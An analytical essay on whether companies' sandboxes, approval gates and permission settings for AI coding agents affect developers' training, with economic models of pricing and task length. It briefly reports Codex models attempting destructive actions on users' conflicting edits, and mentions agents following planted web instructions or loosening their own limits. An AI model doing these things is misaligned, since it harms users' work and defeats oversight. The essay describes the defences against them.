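# Whether customers' restrictions on AI agents change what developers train

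## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as files, commands, browsers and business software, to work towards a goal over many steps. Companies that use agents usually limit them by blocking parts of the network, restricting access to files, or requiring a person's approval before certain actions. The model usually comes from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which sells the same model to many other customers with looser or tighter limits. The question is whether these limits affect what developers train, especially their efforts to train agents that work alone for hours.

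Suppose a bank and a start-up both use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The bank leaves network access off and picks the read-only setting. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can then read files and answer questions, but it needs approval to edit files, run commands or use the network. The start-up uses an option nicknamed "yolo", which removes all barriers and requests for approval. OpenAI offers this option but advises against it. By default, in a folder under version control, the agent edits files and runs commands freely inside the project but asks before going outside it or online. Claude Code, a rival coding agent developed by Anthropic, has a similar range. It has a mode that skips requests for approval, and a setting that lets companies forbid that mode.

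If both firms choose the same version, they run the same model. The bank's settings take effect immediately and only at the bank. How, if at all, do those settings affect the next model?

### The parts of an agent and how developers train them

A model's weights are numbers set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes them as the strengths of the connections between the model's artificial neurons, which the training algorithm adjusts when the model makes mistakes. All users of a model share the same weights, so changing them affects both the bank and the start-up.

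In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes after pre-training, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a test, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent makes its attempts inside an RL environment, a simulated or real setting with its own tools and tasks. Some of these tasks are long-horizon, meaning that they take many dependent steps or would take a skilled person hours or days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from training after pre-training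 and from extra computation when the model is used. A customer's influence on training would therefore matter most in this later training.

The wrapper is everything around the model that limits or directs it without changing its weights. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four parts: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment where the agent runs. Only the model contains weights. A company that tells its expenses agent to flag anything over a hundred dollars changes the harness but not the model.

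A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs on a laptop, the operating system enforces these limits regardless of which commands the model produces. In the cloud version, it runs in an isolated container on machines that OpenAI manages.

An approval gate holds an action until a person or an automated check allows it. A permission prompt is a gate that shows the request to the user on screen. Codex customers can also send eligible requests to a second AI agent, which looks for signs of data theft, credential probing, weakened security or destruction. People who answer many prompts tend to pay less attention to each one, a decline known as approval fatigue.

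Sandboxes and gates restrict an agent in different ways. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's permission modes, the mode determines whether the agent asks before an action, while the sandbox determines what the action can reach once it runs. The bank in the example uses both, and neither changes the model's weights.

### Capability, propensity and product

A restriction could change three things, and people who argue about "feedback" from customers often leave open which of them they mean.

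Capability is what a model can do when it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical version of this definition, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Propensity is what a model tends to do when it is free to choose. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a study of how agents behave under ordinary and pressured conditions, makes the same distinction. For example, a model may be able to ask before it deletes a file but seldom do so. The product is the model together with its wrapper, and it determines what the agent may do for a given customer, including whether it can delete files at all.

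European regulation uses a similar division. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, lists capabilities, propensities and "affordances" as separate sources of risk. Affordances include access to tools and the level of human oversight, which the wrapper largely determines. The code classifies a lack of reliability as a propensity, whereas the philosophical definition makes reliable success part of having a capability. Demand for reliability could therefore count as demand for a capability or a propensity.

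Capability and propensity also differ in shape. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula in psychological testing, in which the chance of success at a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the odds turn, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More capability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

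P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper ends of an ideal band, and A scales the peak to 1. Success is likely inside the band and less likely on either side of it. One example offers a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500, and a reckless model and a timid model both choose badly. The researchers pushed models from six families toward more or less of traits such as risk aversion, and found that propensity and capability together predicted results better than either did alone. Their propensity tests used multiple-choice questions, so the result applies to long agent runs only by analogy.

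The analogy is helpful for permission prompts. An agent that asks too rarely will eventually destroy something, and one that asks at every step saves nobody any work. The ideal band depends on the customer. The bank's wrapper stops every write, so the bank could tolerate a model that never asked on its own. The start-up has no such gate and relies mostly on the model's own restraint to protect its files. The more permissive customer may therefore have the stronger interest in a careful model.

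OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document published with one version of the model, recounts that the cloud product first launched with no network access. Users said they understood the risks and wanted to decide for themselves, so OpenAI let them control access for each project. Their feedback clearly changed the product, but OpenAI could add this control without changing the model's weights, and it is doubtful whether the feedback changed the model.

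The same document describes a change in propensity. OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's edits. It therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. It also added instructions to one version of the product so that the agent would clarify such conflicts with the user before continuing, so it treated the same problem in both the weights and the wrapper. Training did change this time, but OpenAI attributes this to its own observation of the models. Customers' complaints may have prompted OpenAI to look, though the document mentions none. Neither episode involves a change in capability, because a model can learn to respect other people's edits without becoming better or worse at programming.

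Longer agent runs are poor evidence that anyone trained the agent differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic suggests that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed.

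### Two opposed answers

One answer is that developers train what paying customers will deploy. A developer earns money when customers run its agents, and a customer that approves every write by hand runs them slowly and on small jobs. If most large buyers behave like the bank, few will let a model work unattended for anything near the ten hours it can manage, and a sensible developer would assign its researchers and chips to something else. But the bank's gates also show which work it would hand over if it trusted the agent more, so a developer might instead train harder on long tasks, with more weight on reliability and judgement, in the hope that the bank will remove the gates. Both would be real influences, but they would change the amount of long-horizon training in opposite directions, so anyone who holds this view needs to specify which one they mean.

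The network episode gives the view some support, since it shows that users' wishes reach the people who design the product. It does not show whether those wishes also reach the people who plan training runs.

The opposing answer is that the wrapper meets customers' demand for caution, while training follows benchmarks and the developers' own needs. The bank already gets what it wants from a settings file that an administrator can change in an afternoon, so it has little reason to press for different weights. The developer would also gain little by offering them. Cautious and permissive customers share one set of weights, with the differences left to the wrapper, and a less able model would disappoint the start-up while giving the bank nothing new. Developers also compete on published test scores and want agents for their own engineering and research, where the bank's restrictions don't apply.

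Two facts make this answer plausible. First, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them rely on just three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Each family contains several versions, so these agents may not all run the same weights, but a separate model for each cautious industry seems unlikely. Second, OpenAI (2026), in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, describes rules that its own employees cannot override. Codex must stay inside the sandbox, some internet addresses are blocked, and unfamiliar ones need approval. No customer is better placed than OpenAI to train caution into the weights, yet OpenAI still relies on a wrapper for its own protection, though it may do both.

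As they stand, these are arguments from incentives. They make each answer reasonable and settle nothing about how much training either one explains.

### What would count as feedback

A change in training that follows a customer's demand, and would not have happened without it, would distinguish the two answers.

A restriction becomes a demand when the customer lets the developer know, through a contract, a complaint or a refusal to buy, that it would deploy more if the model were different. A bank that turns off an agent's network access and is content with the result has made no demand. Developers improve models so much between releases that some improvement will follow almost any request, so the order of events alone is too weak a sign that a request caused a change.

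The hardest condition to test is that the change "would not have happened without it". *Trustworthy agents in practice* reports that Anthropic places Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing over assuming. A cautious bank would welcome that. But Anthropic also presents the ability to recognise uncertainty as a safety property that complements permission systems, and a developer with that belief might train for it even if it had no banks among its customers. The training therefore doesn't show whether customers' restrictions caused it.

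Better evidence would be a developer's dated account of a customer that refused to deploy an agent and of the training tasks the developer added in response. Comparing two developers with similar technology but different customers could also help. If only the one with cautious customers trains for a certain behaviour, demand is a more likely cause. If both make the change at the same time, or one began before any customer asked, demand is a less likely cause. Outsiders would have almost no way to know if a developer dropped a plan for long-horizon training because it saw no buyers, since there would be no model to document. The absence of public evidence is therefore only weak evidence against the view that caution holds training back.

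A restriction could affect a model's weights in several ways. It could reduce revenue from autonomous agents and therefore the budget for training them. It could alter the usage data that developers collect, since an agent stopped at an approval gate leaves no record of what it would have done next. Developers also buy RL environments and graders from outside suppliers, who might model their tasks on the restricted workplaces that customers run. Customers may press for reliability or for policy adherence, which means that the agent follows the deploying company's rules, such as who may receive a refund, even when a user asks otherwise. A developer may train the model to ask before consequential actions, building some of an approval gate's function into the weights. Finally, a customer can pay for reinforcement fine-tuning, which is further reinforcement learning on the customer's own tasks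 with its own grader. This certainly changes weights, but only in a version that no other customer uses.

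## How companies restrict AI agents and how much autonomy they leave them

Each of these routes starts with a cautious customer, so it matters how cautious customers are and what form their caution takes. Some restrictions limit what an agent can access, while others limit how long it can work on its own. An agent that can write to only one folder and has no network access can still work in that folder all night, but one that needs approval for every command has to stop each time until someone responds. Requiring constant approval would therefore give developers much more reason to doubt that long-horizon training is worthwhile than restricting access would.

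### What an action has to get past

Suppose an insurer leaves Codex on its default settings and asks it to fix a bug in the company's claims software. The agent decides it needs to download a package from the internet and change a file in a neighbouring project.

One way to restrict an AI agent is to limit the passwords, files and tools it can reach. In the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex, each job begins with a setup phase that has network access and any secrets the customer has stored, and that installs the packages the customer has specified. Codex removes the secrets before it starts the agent, so the agent can't leak them. The agent then works offline by default. On a laptop, the agent shares the machine with the developer's own files, and OpenAI lets customers make chosen files, such as local secrets, unreadable to it. Claude Code is looser. Anthropic warns in *Configure the sandboxed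 Bash tool* that, even with the sandbox on, commands can read files containing login credentials until someone adds those files to a blocked list.

Companies can also choose which tools an agent may use, but this leaves gaps. Anthropic's *Set up Claude Code for your organization* gives the example of a company that blocks Claude's web-fetching tool but leaves the command line open. The agent can still reach any address with an ordinary download command.

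A sandbox closes this gap because its network limits apply to every program the agent's commands start. Codex can edit its workspace by default, but the project's version history and Codex's own settings folder there are read-only, which makes it harder for the agent to loosen its own limits. For web searches, Codex uses a stored index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages, which lowers the risk that the agent obeys instructions planted on a website.

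In Claude Code, a user or administrator has to switch the sandbox on. Commands can then write only in the working folder, and the user must approve each new internet domain. If the computer lacks the necessary software, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox. An administrator can set it not to start instead.

The insurer's agent needs approval for two actions because they are outside its sandbox. Codex also asks before any action that a connected app labels destructive, a check that depends on the app's maker having labelled the action correctly. A company can add rules that allow, forbid or require approval for commands that begin with certain words. If it has handed approvals to a second AI agent, that agent refuses the most dangerous actions outright and allows high-risk ones only if the user has sufficiently authorized them. If the review malfunctions,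 the action doesn't run.

Managed settings, which an administrator installs on every developer's machine, determine who may change these limits. They override almost anything the developer sets. The sample file in Anthropic's *Managed settings* blocks the agent from reading two files, disables the mode that skips approval, and makes Claude Code ignore developers' own permission rules. According to *Claude Code permissions sandboxing*, a guide from the University of Vermont's IT department, users can't undo some rules, such as a managed ban on a tool or path, but they can widen the sandbox's reading limits. Anthropic offers another setting that prevents this widening. At least in mid-2026, though, no setting stopped developers from adding to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox.

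Finally, the company can check what the agent did. Codex's log export is off by default, but customers can turn it on. The logs record the results of the agent's actions and each approval decision, including whether a person or a setting made it. OpenAI also advises customers to treat the agent's code like any other proposed change, by reading it and running tests before accepting it. This review doesn't reduce the agent's autonomy while it works, because it begins after the agent has finished.

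Product defaults are weak evidence of what customers want, because developers also choose them for safety and to protect their own reputations, but the direction in which defaults change is still informative. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledged that users couldn't start a large task and walk away, because the default asked them to approve every file change and command. In the new auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that go beyond the request, touch unfamiliar systems or seem to follow hostile text that Claude has read.

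Auto mode became the default for individual and small-team plans in August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Later versions extend it to interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. In this mode, Anthropic also nudges Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, which changes how often the agent stops without changing the model's weights.

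Anthropic also presents the sandbox as a way to let Claude run most commands without asking for permission. A cautious company can therefore use either tool to tightly limit what an agent can reach and still let it work for long stretches.

### How long Claude Code works alone

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 study by Anthropic, used two sets of records. One came from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a whole session. The other was a random sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's public programming interface (API), where it can't link actions into sessions. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the records and didn't read them themselves.

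A turn in Claude Code runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. The 99.9th percentile, roughly the longest turn in every thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

Users gave Claude more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

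Some of this difference may come from who remains in the data. The analysis covers people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was a very heavy user and may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Claude Code also asked for manual approval by default at the time, so some users may only have been switching to the setting they had always wanted.

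Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its main argument is that the longest turns grew smoothly. If the models' limited abilities had kept turns short, the length of these turns should have jumped with each better model.

A steady curve could have causes other than the bigger tasks and product improvements that Anthropic mentions. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, and users may not all have switched to a new model on the day it appeared, so a sudden jump could look like a gradual rise. Turns can also last longer because the agent is slow, or end sooner because it splits the work among several helpers. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that this happened because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned from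 holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks. Such changes can move the curve even if the models and users' trust in them stay the same.

Anthropic has two further pieces of evidence for the overhang. The first is that Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This shows that people could step in less and still get better results, but better models would also produce this pattern. The second is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic compares this with the 99.9th percentile of turn length, about 42 minutes, but cautions that the two aren't directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a human would need, in a test where mistakes have no consequences,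 whereas turn length is the time the model actually runs.

I think the overhang probably exists, but its size is unproven. Besides customers' habits, the model's own behavior limits its autonomy, because it ends many turns itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval for an action.

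The API records cover agents in thousands of customers' own products. Claude classified 80% of actions as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% as having a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% as irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, perhaps because checking each step becomes impractical when there are many. The sample gives extra weight to agents that take many actions, and Anthropic can't see checks elsewhere in a customer's systems. Even so, safeguards of some kind appear to be normal, and they seem to loosen on the long tasks where long-horizon training matters most.

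### Agents in production

Companies have given agents less autonomy outside coding tools. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described systems in production or on trial. Sixty of those 86 answered the question about autonomy. In 68% of their systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Research prototypes ran for considerably more steps.

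Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had also fixed the order of the work in advance. An insurance agent, for example, looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It handles each step by itself but can't change the sequence. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in live computer systems, writes a report and proposes a fix, which engineers then carry out. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent, which moves old code to newer versions of a data-processing system, works inside a sandbox where automated tests check the results.

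The teams said they limited steps because of complicated problems, unpredictable plans and delays. When 29 survey respondents ranked their difficulties, 38% put technical performance first, a category that includes reliability. Compliance and user trust came first for 17%, and governance for 3%. If these answers are typical, many runs are short more because agents make mistakes than because rules forbid long ones, and the same companies might allow more steps if models were more reliable. But Pan and colleagues think regular human involvement may last as a deliberate design choice.

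The survey data come from April to November 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks and present their results as qualitative evidence more than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. A "step" is also hard to compare with a turn in Claude Code, since a coding agent might take ten steps within a minute. I would rely on the survey for the kinds of limits companies chose in 2025, and much less for the exact share of companies that use them today.

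### Large firms and individual developers

An individual developer can change Claude Code's permission mode with a keystroke, and many prefer whatever lets the agent keep working. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Daniel Vaughan, 2026) describes "full-auto", an option that let Codex work inside its sandbox without asking for approval. OpenAI never listed it in the tool's help text, but developers used it widely in automated scripts because it was the easiest way to make the agent run. OpenAI has since removed the option, though other settings can have the same effect.

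In a large firm, an administrator can make this choice for everyone. Anthropic changed the default for individuals and small teams first, and said it would email administrators of its Enterprise plan before changing theirs. Organisations that use its settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in the mode that asks before most actions. Their developers can switch to auto mode unless an administrator has turned it off. But large technology companies don't necessarily want constant approvals. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes an internal policy under which everyday actions inside a boundary should proceed without interruption and only riskier ones should stop for review.

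These extra controls haven't kept large companies from adopting agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. For coding agents, the share was 31% at large organisations and about 20% overall. The respondents came from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, and no more than 12% of them were scaling agents in any single function. About a fifth said that running costs had constrained their use of AI, so some companies hold back because of cost rather than distrust of the agent.

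A company can also use agents widely while giving them little autonomy. An insurer could give ten thousand employees a claims agent that stops for approval after every four steps. The insurer would count as scaling agents and might pay the developer a great deal, but it would give the developer little reason to train a model to work alone for hours.

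## Why one model sold to every customer can separate caution from training

A developer pays for training once, however many companies use the model, so it can spread the cost over all of them. A wrapper costs each company little to set up and the developer almost nothing. An insurer that stops its claims agent every four steps therefore gives the developer no reason to train a less able model, as long as enough other customers will pay for a more able one.

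### When a developer stops training for longer tasks

A hypothetical developer has 100 customers. Each customer will pay 1 unit of money for each hour of task length that an agent can handle, up to a cap, the longest it would let an agent run. Eighty customers have a cap of 1 hour, fifteen have a cap of 8 hours, and five have no cap. Training an agent to handle tasks one hour longer costs the developer 10 units. We assume for now that the developer can collect the full amount each customer is willing to pay.

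The developer gains by extending training as long as the next hour brings in more than it costs. If n(T) is the number of customers whose cap is longer than T hours, and i is what an extra hour is worth to the developer for its own use, training continues past T when

n(T) + i > 10.

Before the developer's own use is counted, the first hour is worth 100 units because every customer will use it. Each further hour up to the eighth is worth 20 units, and each hour after that only 5, so training stops at 8 hours. The 80 cautious customers don't affect that stopping point, because hours 2 to 8 would still be worth 20 units each if all of them left.

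The fifteen customers in the middle matter much more. If they lower their cap to 1 hour, every hour after the first is worth only 5 units, so training stops at 1 hour.

If the developer also uses the model and values each extra hour at 6 units, the total value of each hour beyond 8 is 11 units. This exceeds the constant cost of 10, so training would continue past 8 hours whether or not the fifteen customers had lowered their cap, and it would never stop. In practice the cost of each extra hour would probably rise, and training would end once an hour cost more than 11 units. The result depends heavily on how much the developer values its own use. At 4 units per hour, the total would be 9, and training would stop at 8 hours with the original customers and at 1 hour with the more cautious ones.

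| Who wants longer tasks | Value of the first hour | Value of each hour from 2 to 8 | Value of each hour beyond 8 | Training stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 customers | 100 | 20 | 5 | 8 hours |
| The 80 cautious customers leave | 20 | 20 | 5 | 8 hours |
| The 15 lower their cap to 1 hour | 100 | 5 | 5 | 1 hour |
| All 100 customers, plus the developer | 106 | 26 | 11 | Beyond 8 hours |
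| The 15 lower their cap, plus the developer | 106 | 11 | 11 | Beyond 8 hours |

These numbers are invented, so they don't show how far a real developer will go. But they suggest that counting cautious companies is a poor way to predict what developers will train. Most of the production systems Pan and colleagues surveyed allowed only short runs, but the minority that allowed longer ones may matter more to a developer deciding whether to train for longer tasks.

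### How prices decide which customers count

So far the developer has collected each customer's full value. Suppose instead that it can sell only one version at one price. An 8-hour model is worth 8 units to twenty customers and 1 unit to the other eighty. At a price of 8 units, the developer sells to twenty customers and takes in 160 units, which leaves 80 after the cost of training. It could also train a 1-hour model and sell it to everyone for 1 unit, which brings in 100 units and leaves 90. The 1-hour model is more profitable, this time because of the cautious customers. If there were fewer than 70 of them, the 8-hour model would be more profitable.

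*Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) analysed the general problem of a monopolist that chooses a product's quality as well as its price. Prices don't reflect how much quality is worth to "inframarginal" consumers, who would have bought anyway. The seller responds to the marginal customer, who is only just willing to buy. At a price of 1 unit, that customer is a company with a 1-hour cap, which would pay nothing extra for an agent that runs longer. Twenty others would pay seven units more, but with a single price the developer can't collect that money without losing the eighty companies with the cap.

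A seller can avoid this problem by offering several versions. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, study a seller that pays to create the best version of a product and can then copy it, or make worse versions of it, at no further cost. One of their examples is Microsoft Word, whose basic subscribers receive the same code as premium subscribers, with some functions switched off.

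In their model the seller improves the best version until

(1 − F(b)) · (b + g′(q)) = c′(q).

Here q is the quality of the best version, and c′(q) is the cost of raising it slightly. The taste for quality of the least keen buyer of the best version is b, and 1 − F(b) is the share of buyers at least as keen. The term g′(q) is the part of the benefit that is the same for everyone, so b + g′(q) is what that least keen buyer would pay for the improvement. The left side is therefore a price increase multiplied by the share of buyers who pay it. Buyers of weaker versions add nothing to it, because improving the best version doesn't change what they get or pay.

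With two versions, the developer in the example can charge 1 unit for an agent that stops after an hour and 8 units for the full one. It takes in 80 units from the cautious customers and 160 from the rest, and training goes back to 8 hours. Dall'Ara and Sartori reach a similar result by forbidding the seller to offer versions. More buyers then get the undamaged product, but the seller invests less in its quality.

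Unlike either seller, a planner who wanted the greatest total benefit would give everybody the best version and improve it until the cost equalled the average benefit across all buyers, including the cautious ones. A profit-seeking seller with several versions leaves cautious buyers out of this calculation, so customers' caution can be widespread and still have no effect on how good the best version becomes.

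Unlike a Word subscriber, a bank that turns on approval gates limits the product itself. It has access to the full model, so the developer needs some other way to charge it less, and charging for use helps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the company's flagship model in September 2026, gives a standard price of $10 per million tokens (small pieces of text) sent to the model and $50 per million tokens it produces. An agent that works for eight hours will usually process far more tokens than one that stops after an hour. Usage is an imperfect measure of the abilities a customer uses, because ten thousand employees running short tasks can also use a great many tokens, but a light user still avoids paying for abilities it doesn't use.

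Customers' caution would affect training if the developer had to build each customer's version separately. In *Monopoly and Product Quality*, Mussa and Rosen analysed a market where each level of quality has its own cost per unit and the seller produces different varieties for different customers. A carmaker, for instance, pays for alloy wheels on every car that has them. If models were like this, a developer could save money by making the bank a model that handled only short tasks. The bank's caution would then affect the weights of its own model, but not those of other customers' models.

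Each use of a model costs money because it requires chips and electricity, which gives developers a reason to sell smaller models as well as large ones. But once a developer has trained a model to handle long tasks, it doesn't have to pay for that training again when a customer gives the model short ones.

### One set of weights with several levels of access

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. When Fable 5 receives certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model, it automatically passes them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

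Their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, share "identical model weights", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Vetted customers can get Mythos 5.1 with looser safeguards for the life sciences, and Anthropic plans a similar programme for cybersecurity. Other companies can benefit from Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Claude Security, which is available to every customer on the Enterprise plan. It uses the model to scan code for weaknesses and suggest repairs for a person to review. This review step probably makes it easier for Anthropic to offer the less restricted configuration widely.

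Anthropic can adjust the safeguards without changing the weights because the safeguards rely on classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. They are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, a model with weaker cyber skills, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin. The shared weights improved most in a group of areas that included long-horizon agent work, and the model the general public uses has that improvement despite its tighter limits.

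This is good evidence that a developer can change the restrictions without changing the weights. It is weaker evidence about customers' influence, because Anthropic chose these limits to prevent misuse, and they concern dangerous subjects more than the length of a task. A bank that asked for an agent limited to shorter tasks would be making a different kind of request.

OpenAI's Astra follows a similar pattern. OpenAI sells it through ChatGPT, its API and the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon. At launch, the model refused advanced cybersecurity work, such as writing a program to prove that a weakness can be exploited. OpenAI planned to loosen this restriction for defenders through a programme called Daybreak. On the Enterprise plan, Astra was off until an administrator enabled it.

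### The separate coding models

OpenAI has also trained separate models for one group of customers. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes a coding model that OpenAI promised not to deploy for general chat. OpenAI started from an update to its general reasoning model and trained it on ordinary software work, such as reviewing code and proposing changes. Codex-Max was also the company's first model trained to keep working after it fills its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. It condenses the earlier work and continues, which lets it work coherently over millions of tokens in a single task.

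Programmers' needs, or OpenAI's view of them, therefore did influence the model's training. But OpenAI divided its customers by the kind of work they did, not by how cautious they were. It also used the separate training to prepare the model for longer tasks, while the product's default settings kept the agent offline and inside its workspace.

The division then narrowed. In February 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-5.3-Codex as combining the skills of its previous coding model with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2, its general model. GPT-5.3-Codex still wasn't meant for conversation. By the time of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, OpenAI was using one version of the model in Codex, its API and ChatGPT's work mode, and a slightly different version for ordinary chat. Astra is a general model used across these products.

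This fits the economics of fixed costs, since two lines of models need two rounds of training and testing. Another possible explanation is that skills at coding and other office work improved each other, so that a separate coding model stopped being better at coding. Either way, a separate line for cautious customers would be harder to justify than one for programmers, who wanted a model that did something new, because a company that wants less autonomy can get it from the settings.

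### What the example leaves out

Cautious customers help to pay for the model even when they don't affect where training stops. Suppose the developer must spend another 100 units on a base model before it can train for task length. With versions for both groups, it takes in 240 units and spends 180, for a profit of 60. Without the 80 cautious customers, it takes in 160 and loses 20. Stopping at 8 hours would still be the right choice if it built the model, but it might not build it. Widespread caution would therefore be far more serious if it made companies cancel their contracts than if it made them change their settings.

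Competition can have the same effect. If a rival gives away a model that handles 1-hour tasks, the developer in the example can charge only for hours 2 to 8. Twenty customers paying 7 units each bring in 140 units, which doesn't cover costs of 180. Dall'Ara and Sartori get a related result when several firms commit to a level of quality and then compete on price. The price of the second-best quality falls to zero, and one firm has a monopoly on anything better. The best version tends to be worse than a lone monopolist's, although more buyers receive it undamaged. A price of zero is an extreme case, since AI developers still charge for models that rivals can nearly match. Developers may also compete for cautious companies by offering better administrative controls, which changes the wrapper.

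Customers also pay for things other than task length, especially reliability. Suppose each of the 80 cautious customers would pay 0.3 units for one extra point of reliability, and that a point costs 10 units to train. Together they would pay 24 units, more than the 20 units that an hour of task length brings in between hours 2 and 8. A developer with plenty of chips would train for both, but one short of chips would train for reliability first, so the cautious customers would delay long-horizon training without asking for less of it. However, mistakes accumulate over a long task, so a more reliable model can often handle longer tasks too. In that case, the cautious customers' money would help fund the ability to do longer tasks.

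Finally, customers' caps can rise with experience, as they seem to have done among Claude Code's users. In the earlier case, only five customers would let an agent run for more than an hour. If the developer expects ten others to accept 8-hour tasks once they have seen an agent complete some, each hour from 2 to 8 is worth 15 units instead of 5, enough to justify the training. The developer would then train for longer tasks than its customers currently allow, and outsiders could easily conclude that it had ignored its customers, even though it based the decision on what it expected them to allow later.

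### How strongly research follows the size of a market

In the example, training jumps from 1 hour to 8 as soon as enough customers want it. Real research budgets probably change more smoothly, and economists disagree about how strongly they respond.

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) sets out a theory of which inputs to production new technology will favour. A price effect encourages inventions that make scarce inputs more productive, while a market size effect encourages inventions for abundant ones. The strength of these effects depends on how easily producers can swap one input for the other. If swapping is easy enough, making an input more plentiful can attract so much invention that its relative price rises in the long run.

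Acemoglu wrote about inputs such as skilled and unskilled labour, but one can apply the theory to agents by treating supervised and unattended work as the two inputs. If most companies supervise their agents closely, the market size effect would favour inventions that improve supervised agents, such as reports that a reviewer can check quickly. These improvements would attract more customers to supervised agents, which would lead to more research on them. This cycle could keep companies cautious even after models had become good enough to work alone. The argument is weaker when both kinds of work use the same weights, because training for one will often improve the other.

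Evidence on the strength of the market size effect comes from medicine. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) used changes in the American population, which alter demand for some drugs regardless of what drug companies do. It found about 5% more new non-generic drugs in a category when the potential market was 1% larger. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) used newer methods and data and found a smaller effect, 0.23% more innovation for a 1% larger market. It estimated that supporting one new chemical compound takes an average of $2.5 billion in additional revenue.

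If the market for a type of drug shrank by a tenth, the number of new drugs would fall by little more than 2% under the later estimate and by 40% or more under the earlier one. Both estimates support the claim that expected sales influence research, which counts against the idea that developers could ignore customers altogether. But a new heart drug earns its money from heart patients, whereas training for long tasks can be useful across many industries and inside the developer's own offices. Caution in one industry should therefore affect the training of a shared model less than a fall in the number of patients affects the development of a drug.

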